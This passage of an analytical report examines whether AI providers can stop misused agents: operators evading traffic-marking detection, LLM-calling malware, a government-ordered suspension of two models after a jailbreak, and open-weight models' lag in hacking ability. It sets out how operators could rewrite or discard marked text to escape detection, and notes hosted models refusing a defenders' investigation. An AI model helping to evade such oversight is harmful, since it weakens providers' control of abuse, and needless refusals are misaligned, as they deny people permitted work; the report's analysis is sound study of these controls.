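In the table's fifth column, the operator knows every possible marker, but not which ones the authority picked, and rewrites each one wherever it appears. This barely affects detection in web pages, which repeat their subject and style in many places. In conversations, detection falls to 19%.

Chocron and colleagues argue that an operator who removes the markers makes the agent perform worse, because the markers are part of what the agent needs to understand. The operator would have to remove 28 of the 30 patterns from everything the agent reads to be certain of escaping a three-of-five test. Removing 15 of them completely would give an even chance of escaping. In a test with nine markers, targeted rewriting more than doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them. In a test with six markers, the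 hacking agent solved 17% of its challenges instead of 39%.

These losses come from different settings than the detection rates in the table, so it isn't clear how much an operator would lose to get that drop to 19%. A scammer who only needs to keep somebody talking might manage without a few names and numbers. Losing them would matter more to the hacking agent, because it depends on exact details.

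An operator could instead have the agent ignore any message that might contain enough markers. In the strict six-of-nine test, that meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations, and few scams would still work after losing that many. On this evidence, the method should work very well against careless operators and reasonably well against hackers, but a patient operator of a chat agent could probably get past it.

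### Malware that carries its own key

Some hostile operators leave their account key where anyone can find it, because they write malware that calls a hosted model from the victim's computer and the program needs a key to do so. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes how SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for such programs. The team searched a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files, for providers' keys, which have recognisable formats. It also looked for prompts written into the programs.

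The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were harmless programs with leaked keys, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so these figures are a poor measure of how common such malware is. But some of the files were real malware, including MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known example. Delamotte's *LLM Malware In the Wild* lists tasks that such programs give to commercial models, including writing phishing emails, sorting victims and generating malicious code on the infected machine.

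Ordinary malware carries its harmful code, which antivirus software can be updated to recognise. A program that gets its code from a model after infecting a computer is harder to recognise, but it can't get new code without a working key. When the provider revokes a key, every copy of the program that uses that key immediately loses access to the model. An attacker can release a new version with a new key, but the old copies stay cut off unless the attacker can still update them.

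In this case, the provider has little trouble identifying the account. Whoever finds the file can send the key to the provider, which can look up the account without planting a marker or searching conversation logs. The account holder may be innocent, since attackers can use stolen keys, but revoking a stolen key also protects its owner.

PromptLock, ransomware that Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro also discuss, used a downloadable model, so no provider could disable it by revoking a key. Defenders would have to find and disconnect the machine that runs the model, or deal with the malware on each infected computer.

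### Open models and resold access

Attackers with access to open models still have reasons to use hosted ones. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government bodies. An attack that uses two providers is harder for either to recognise, because each has logs of only part of it.

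Nobody knows how many attackers avoid the big providers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions in its summary of Anthropic's threat reports that the company can detect misuse only of its own models. More sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers for that reason, so the cases that providers publish probably underrepresent the most capable attackers.

An attacker could also buy access to a hosted model from an illicit reseller. Unlike an open model on the attacker's own hardware, resold access still goes through an account on a provider's servers, so a planted marker could lead the provider to that account. But the account may belong to the reseller or to a customer whose key was stolen, and several buyers may be sharing it. The provider can close the account without knowing who is using it, and the agent then stops until its operator buys access to another one.

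## What happened when access was cut off?

Providers routinely close individual accounts, mostly out of public view, but some larger interruptions in 2026 were publicly documented. The biggest came in June, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers. In April, Anthropic had stopped letting OpenClaw users run their agents on cheap Claude subscriptions, and ordinary outages interrupted service several times that summer. These interruptions give some evidence of how quickly a cut-off works, whom it affects and how easily users find a replacement, though none was intended as a test of whether agents can be stopped.

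### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, especially against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

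Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak with White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. Jassy spoke to the Treasury secretary the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

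Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm Eastern time, according to Axios's source at the company, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that put both under export controls. Anthropic posted a notice that it had suspended them at about 8:50 pm, according to IsDown's copy, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

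The shutdown was complete less than five hours after the legal order, and a little over a day after Jassy's call. Most of Friday was spent arguing. OpenAI had needed nine days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own models, but this time nobody had to trace anything, because the order named the models.

Companies that resold Fable 5 also cut off access within hours. Amazon's cloud division posted a notice at about 9:26 pm that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, the same day. Operators could not get around the suspension by buying the same model from a licensed cloud, as they might have if Anthropic had acted alone.

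### An order about foreign nationals

The order required government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national inside the United States, could use the models, but it didn't tell Anthropic to switch them off. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner within the country as a "deemed export". Herrera and Nolan note that the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

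Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries and could have blocked every other foreign country, but that would not have been enough, because a network or billing address doesn't reveal a person's citizenship. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. So Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The company described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure counts people with access, not running agents.

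Anthropic had made a much narrower cut a few weeks earlier, when the government asked it to end one telecommunications company's access to an earlier Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it complied quickly. Anthropic could do this because it had approved each organisation with access to Mythos by name. Fable 5, however, was open to the public, and Anthropic knew who paid for each account but not who used it. A company with thousands of staff may use one account for all of them, and an agent that works for a whole office has no nationality to check.

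This is another form of the attribution problem. A provider that cuts off all its users because it can't tell them apart needs a reason strong enough to justify the harm to those it didn't need to stop. In June, that reason was the threat of prosecution.

### Was the model dangerous enough?

The administration based its case on what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Commerce acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and because Anthropic would not pause the release. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to teiss, and the government saw a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused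 (Fortune, 2026).

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through a review by several departments, and said this kind of letter doesn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. By the end of June, Anthropic had tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the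 same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. These tests are good evidence that the Amazon technique released nothing unusual, but weaker evidence about what another technique might release. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks most of a model's abilities.

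If Anthropic's results are right, the suspension removed very little of the ability that had alarmed the government, because other available models had it too. Anyone who wanted to repeat the Amazon demonstration on 13 June could have used Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was still serving, or downloaded Kimi.

### What the agents did next

Anthropic's other models kept running, so the obvious replacement for Fable 5 was another Claude model on the same account. The clearest record of agents making that switch comes from Notion, which sells software for notes and documents. Its customers can set up Custom Agents to do recurring work and choose the model behind them. Notion told customers that Custom Agents set to Fable 5 would use Opus 4.8 instead, according to the copy of its notice in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). The loss of Fable 5 lasted almost 19 days, and the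 copy lists its severity as "minor".

Requests to Fable 5 through the AI gateway of Netlify, a web-hosting company, failed. Netlify's notice in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) mentions no automatic replacement, so an agent that called Fable 5 this way would have stopped until someone changed its settings, unless its program listed a second model. Netlify marked the incident resolved after two days, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned. GitHub pointed Copilot users to the other Claude models in the menu.

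Some companies may not have known which of their agents were affected. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised clients to find internal tools and autonomous agents that called either model and disable or reroute them. It also told them to check model aliases (names that can point to the newest version) and the rules for falling back to another model. Software that automatically adopts the latest model could have switched to Fable 5 on its release and lost it three days later, without anyone at the company choosing either change.

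No one seems to have published how many agents stopped, or for how long. Fable 5 was so new that few businesses can have built much on it. That probably made switching away from it easier than it would have been after a year of use, when prompts and tests had been tuned to its behavior.

### Where the traffic went

The nearest thing to a measurement of switching is *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blogger's study of traffic on the reseller OpenRouter. It counts the tokens that customers sent to each developer's models in the four weeks around the suspension. (For the first and third weeks, the table derives Anthropic's traffic from its share of the total.)

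| Week in June | All traffic, trillions of tokens | Anthropic's traffic, trillions | Anthropic's share | OpenAI's share | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 24 | 4.6 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 9–15 (release and suspension) | 29 | 6.0 | 20.7% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 5.7 | 17.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 5.6 | 17.6% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

The blogger concludes that GLM, Z.ai's model family, took most of what Anthropic lost, but the timing suggests something else. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a strong and cheap open-weight model, on 16 June, four days after the suspension. If developers had left for GLM because they lost Fable 5, the older GLM-5.1 should have gained users at once. It had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day. On the three days after the suspension it handled between 36 and 50 billion, and even the Monday was below the old average. Its traffic jumped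 to 231 billion on 16 June, the day of the new release. (These daily figures also imply that GLM's share in early June was nearly 2%, not zero.)

So a good new model seems to have drawn most of these users, and would have drawn many of them even without the suspension. The suspension may still have made them more willing to try it. *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic*, a Reuters story in The Standard, cites experts who thought the American restrictions had increased demand for GLM-5.2. One analyst it quotes, Poe Zhao, expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with developers adding GLM for some jobs and keeping their old models for others.

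The week before Fable 5 was released is also a fairer baseline than the week of its release. Compared with that earlier week, Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter was up by more than a fifth at the end of June, while the market had grown by a third. Anthropic lost market share, but most of its customers evidently kept buying from it, presumably by using Opus 4.8 or another Claude model. Its revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the restrictions, and then recovered, according to Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July.

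OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing a line of text, so they are probably among the quickest to switch. Large businesses are slower. Tiezhen Wang, formerly of Hugging Face, told Reuters that migrating a company's AI systems usually takes several months. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to show what such companies would have done if they had permanently lost Fable 5, or all of Claude.

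### The return

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. On 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide through Anthropic's own services, and Notion closed its incident the same day. Customers of the big cloud providers got Fable 5 back soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

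Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. This restriction is far narrower than June's suspension, since an agent loses the strongest model for one request and can use it again for the next. But the classifier took more than two weeks to agree on and build.

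### OpenClaw loses its cheap route to Claude

Anthropic imposed the April restriction on its own, for commercial reasons. Claude Pro and Max subscribers pay a fixed monthly price for use up to a limit, while API customers pay for every token. Many people had connected OpenClaw to their subscriptions, and an agent that runs every half hour and reprocesses its whole history uses far more tokens than someone who chats with Claude in the evening. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the demand unsustainable.

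Claude subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw at 3 pm Eastern on Saturday 4 April, according to Peters (2026), in *Anthropic essentially bans OpenClaw from Claude by making subscribers pay extra*. Anthropic had emailed subscribers the evening before, so operators had less than a day's notice. It planned to extend the rule to all similar tools from other developers within weeks.

Subscribers could still run OpenClaw on Claude by paying for "extra usage" on top of their plan or by using an API key, and Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. The Next Web (2026) reports that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher than before. A bill of that size may stop a hobbyist whose agent sorts email as effectively as a refusal would, but someone who uses an agent to steal money would pay it if the agent earned more than it cost.

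Help with leaving was available before the deadline. Hugging Face published *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) on 27 March, when Anthropic had already begun to limit this use of subscriptions. The guide offers two ways to get an agent going again:

- Use a hosted open-weight model. The operator creates an access token at Hugging Face, runs one command and picks a model from a list. The guide recommends Z.ai's GLM-5 and calls this the quickest way back to a capable agent.
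- Run a model locally. The operator installs a free program called llama.cpp, downloads Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model that runs well in 32 GB of memory, and points OpenClaw to an address on the same computer.

Operators can have an agent follow the steps for them. The guide suggests giving its link to Claude Code or another agent and asking it to move the OpenClaw agents over. An agent that has already lost its model can't do this, but any other working agent can.

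Hugging Face has an interest in the move because it sells access to hosted models, and the guide gives no figures on how well agents worked afterwards. The guide does show that replacing a provider took little technical work by the spring of 2026. It is unknown how many people followed it. OpenClaw users on OpenRouter later relied heavily on Chinese models, but cheaper tokens could also explain that.

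Operators who chose hosted models still depended on a company that could refuse to serve them. But Anthropic's decision may have made it permanently impossible for any provider to cut off the agents that moved to a local model.

### Outages

Operators get no notice of an outage, so it tests whether their agents have a replacement model ready. On 23 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended, Anthropic's remaining models also failed. 9to5Google (2026) got no reply from Opus or Sonnet, and found them down on every Anthropic platform except the one for government. The outage began at 10:19 am Eastern and lasted nearly an hour. An agent that had fallen back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 now needed another company's model as a second fallback.

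Models from one company don't always fail or recover at the same time. After an outage on 5 June, Opus 4.6 was working again at 15:25 UTC, but Opus 4.5 wasn't until 17:29, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*. An agent whose program tried several Claude models could have resumed two hours before one that could use only Opus 4.5.

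Many incidents are also partial. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that Copilot users got errors from Fable 5 for four and a half hours on 16 July. On average only 1.4% of requests failed, with a peak of 31%. At the average rate, an agent making a hundred calls would have had about a three-in-four chance of getting at least one error, but retrying the failed requests would have got past nearly all of the errors. Users could also avoid the problem by choosing another model or using the Auto setting, which chooses one for them.

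None of these notices reports how much traffic moved to competitors. It may not have been much, since the easiest response to an hour-long outage is to wait. But outages have given businesses an ordinary reason to set up automatic switching to another provider, which would also keep an agent running if its access were deliberately cut off.

### The case nobody has tried

Nothing in 2026 came close to testing this kind of off-switch in the hard case, where all the major providers refuse service at the same time and the operators do everything they can to keep their agents running.

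The June suspension covered two models from one company, and a nearly equal substitute was available on the same account. The April restriction changed a price. In both cases, competitors were willing to take the customers. The operators also had no reason to resist. Notion, GitHub and Amazon carried out the June suspension within hours, but a reseller of stolen accounts would not have passed it on to its customers. Nobody had to open accounts under false names, and no agent had been set up to look for a new model by itself.

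Switching was easy in these cases, but it might not be if every large provider refused. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together handled about 29% of OpenRouter's traffic in the last week of June, or about 1.3 trillion tokens a day. That is more than four times the daily traffic GLM-5.2 had picked up by then, and the three companies sell much more of their service directly to customers than through OpenRouter. If all that traffic had to move at once, the companies that host open-weight models might well run short of computing power, raise their prices or turn new customers away. Many ordinary agents would then stop, at least for a while.

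A shortage of that kind would be least effective against the operators it is most important to stop. A determined attacker needs only a tiny part of the remaining capacity and can outbid someone running an office assistant for it, or can prepare a local model in advance. The attacker would mainly lose model quality, and how much that matters depends on how much worse the available open-weight models are than the ones providers have withdrawn.

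## How far do open-weight models trail hosted ones?

An operator who loses access to the best hosted model can switch to an open-weight model that is roughly as capable as the best hosted models were three to seven months earlier. Most measurements from 2026 fall within that range, though they differ in what they test and how they define catching up, and some probably overstate how capable the open-weight models are. It is less clear how much the gap matters, because a model several months behind may still be capable enough to cause the harm that a cut-off is supposed to prevent.

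### Counting back from a score

The lag is usually measured as the time since a closed model first matched or beat the best open-weight model's score on some test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days earlier, so Ergo was about six months behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

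The lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days had built up since. Measuring the lag on release day therefore gives a smaller figure than averaging it over the period between releases.

All of these figures give the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models can match, so they don't show when open-weight models will match today's closed ones. Dborin's *Prediction* projected the trend and forecast a frontier-level open model for 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found a gap of three months.

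### What counts as catching up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points. For the first five months of 2026, it found an average gap of four months and 8 points (90% interval of 7 to 11). Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

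The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of recalculations, so a model that was probably somewhat worse could still qualify. For the same models and data, requiring the open-weight model's best-estimate score to exceed the closed model's raises the average lag to six months.

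The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the second average covers only five months, compared with nearly three years for the first, and the lag varies widely between releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, shows record-setting open-weight models arriving 2.2 to 9.8 months after the closed models they matched.

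*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened each era. In the second era, which began with OpenAI's first reasoning model, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The paper concludes that the time halves with each era, but three eras are weak evidence for that, and six months is well over half of 8.5. Its account of how closed labs jump ahead with a new method, which others then work out and copy, seems sounder.

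### The gap in hacking

General scores are a poor guide to any particular harm. Hacking is the best-studied harmful ability, and the most detailed public comparison is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on short tasks and on long simulated attacks.

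The 70 short tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest are meant for a technically minded beginner and the hardest for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

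The long attacks take place in simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 on average got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it came out.

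AISI estimates that open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats its tests on simulated networks as weaker evidence than its short tasks because there are fewer of them, and the networks had no defenders who might notice the attack. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

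Open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker who switched to V4-Pro could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if failures were mostly bad luck, but not if the model could never get past a certain step.

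The gap looked wider in October, when Epoch AI compared models on a cybersecurity version of its index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, level with the closed models of the spring. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*: 160 for GLM-5.3, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 171 for the two leading closed models in October. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The Epoch and AISI results are also closer than they look, because more than a month of the lag Epoch measured had built up after Z.ai released the weights, whereas AISI counted only up to each model's release.

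### Why one model has several lags

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, and their results show how much the measured gap depends on the test. One group was the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares general ability and hacking separately.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag at release |
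|---|---|---|
| General index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks, CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

One reason for the spread is that developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises a model's score more than its usefulness. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers push harder for high scores on public benchmarks.

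CAISI's results fit this explanation. In its private benchmark, models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language and have to pass hidden tests. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, compared with 60.7 for Opus 4.8, 78.0 for GPT-5.5 and 80.1 for Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on this benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. Part of the contrast may simply be that scores can't differ much on a test where every model gets over 90%.

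The gap may also grow with the length of the task. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a hundred steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, while one that gets 98% right will do so only about 13% of the time. Unless agents can correct their own mistakes, a small difference on short tests becomes a large one over a long job. GLM-5.2's larger lag on AISI's ranges is consistent with this, though AISI couldn't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as building data tools and drafting short reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, none of the models was reliably good enough, and the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks that the best closed models handled fairly well.

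A model's lag can also vary by skill. Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model of the summer, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested its hacking ability, including how well it could turn a known flaw into a working attack. It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Part of the gap was deliberate for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag of three months therefore probably understates how far it trails in hacking.

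For an agent that does long, unfamiliar work, six or seven months is a better guess of the lag than three. But a criminal may lose less than these tests suggest when a provider closes an account. CAISI tested the American models with the providers' outer safeguards switched off, while ordinary customers get them switched on. A hosted model that refuses to help with an attack is less useful to the attacker than a somewhat weaker model that agrees. Refusals can also hinder defenders. In July, hosted models blocked an investigation by Hugging Face's staff, who turned to GLM-5.2 instead.

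### Does the lag matter, or the level?

These figures could mean that cutting off access to hosted models will remain a fairly reliable control. If hosted models stay several months ahead, anyone who needs the best agent has to depend on a provider, and losing access will always set them back by several months. Many users seem to want the best. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 might outscore Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the better products Anthropic had built around it.

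The other way to read the lag is to ask whether open-weight models are capable enough to do a particular harm. Stealing a company's customer records, for example, takes a certain level of ability, and the thief doesn't need a better model than that. Once an open-weight model reaches that level, a thief who is refused by every provider can use it instead, even if the lag stays at four months forever or grows. AISI describes the release of a dangerously capable open-weight model as a persistent and irreversible risk.

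Suppose that in January a provider releases the first model that can break into a typical small company's network and copy its files without human help. An open-weight model with the same ability comes out in May.

In February, somebody uses the hosted model to rob small firms. The provider traces and closes the account. The thief then tries the best open-weight model available, but it gets stuck halfway through each attack. The thefts stop unless the thief can do the difficult steps personally or get another account. If accounts prove too hard to police, the provider can withdraw the model from everyone.

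In June, the provider closes the account of another thief, who downloads the open-weight model from May and carries on. The provider now sells a better model, which open-weight models will match in October if the lag holds, so the thief loses speed and perhaps some of the harder targets. But the small firms are no safer. The first thief, cut off in February, has also been able to start again since May.

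So the value of a cut-off for this harm depends on when it happens. A cut-off on 1 February gains three months, and one on 1 April gains one month. It can gain the full four months only if the provider recognises the danger on the day of release.

AISI calls this interval "preparation time". Defenders with access to the hosted model can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. Four months is probably enough for a large software company to fix many flaws in its current products. It is much less likely to be enough for a small firm with no security staff, or for a hospital with equipment that no longer gets updates.

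The main weakness of the second reading is that the level of capability needed for a harm isn't always fixed. If defenders use the January model to find and repair flaws, fewer will be left for the May model to find, and an attacker may then need a stronger model, which for now only providers have. This helps most with software that updates itself and less with fraud, because people don't become harder to deceive as quickly as models improve. For harms like fraud, an open-weight model that reaches the required level is likely to remain capable enough.

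### Levels that open-weight models have reached

Fable 5, which the government ordered restricted, was released on 9 June and suspended three days later. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download from 4 November, scored higher for general ability by Raschka's figures. Had the suspension been permanent, it would have kept most operators from using a model with Fable 5's general ability for about five months. The delay might have been longer for the hacking ability that worried officials, given what Moonshot removed.

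Mythos Preview is a closer test, because people's fear of it in April was about hacking. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes his earlier argument that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little had visibly changed. He had also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked. By the end of October, after a run of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, he still largely stood by this but was "nervous about it". He thought "fine" understated the turbulence and expense ahead for anyone who hadn't expected them.

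GLM-5.3 may not have caught up with Mythos Preview, since Epoch AI's cybersecurity index scores it five points lower. But it was certainly capable enough to do some kinds of harm. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six versions, at roughly $1,000 each. The result also shows that time to prepare has limited value, because publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before everyone has installed the fix.

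Lambert points out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. Someone using the Firefox flaw would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. Harm therefore doesn't necessarily follow as soon as a model reaches a given level of ability.

### What could widen or close the gap

These lags compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders could test, but labs often have stronger models that outsiders can't test. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also estimate that Fable 5 was released about 114 days after Mythos finished training, assuming that training ended in mid-February. By that estimate, counting from the end of training would lengthen Ergo's lag from six months to nearly ten.

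Withholding a model can give defenders more time to prepare, as when Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders first. But it can also make a cut-off less of a threat, because ordinary operators can't build agents on a model they aren't allowed to call. If providers withheld their best models and sold only weaker ones, an operator who was cut off would lose less by switching to open weights.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, narrows the gap. The developer can collect these outputs in bulk through an ordinary API. American labs and security agencies repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distillation in 2026, and the labs strengthened their defences. Chinese developers then went about two months without a new flagship model, which some observers took as proof that they had depended on copying. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*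 (佘, 2026) argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro refutes this because Moonshot improved the model while the new defences were in place. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July, and would have inherited anything K3 gained from copying.

Closed labs have other advantages that are harder to copy. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their many users. According to the same article, the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability, since developers need revenue to pay for the next model.

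The gap could widen faster if developers stopped publishing weights. Some already keep their stronger models private. Epoch AI's data list Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through an API, although Meta had published the weights of its Llama models. Alibaba also keeps the weights of some of its larger Qwen models private. Even Moonshot first sold Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own API, from 23 October, and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Until the weights were out, Moonshot could have cut off any agent that used the model. Amazon has moved towards open weights with Ergo, so a halt by the Chinese developers alone wouldn't end the supply of open-weight models.

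If all developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the lag would grow by a month every month, and operators who wanted the best agents would depend more and more on providers of hosted models. But anyone with a copy of GLM-5.3 and the hardware to run it would keep whatever abilities it has, including the ones it showed against Firefox.

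## Who can run a strong model without a provider?

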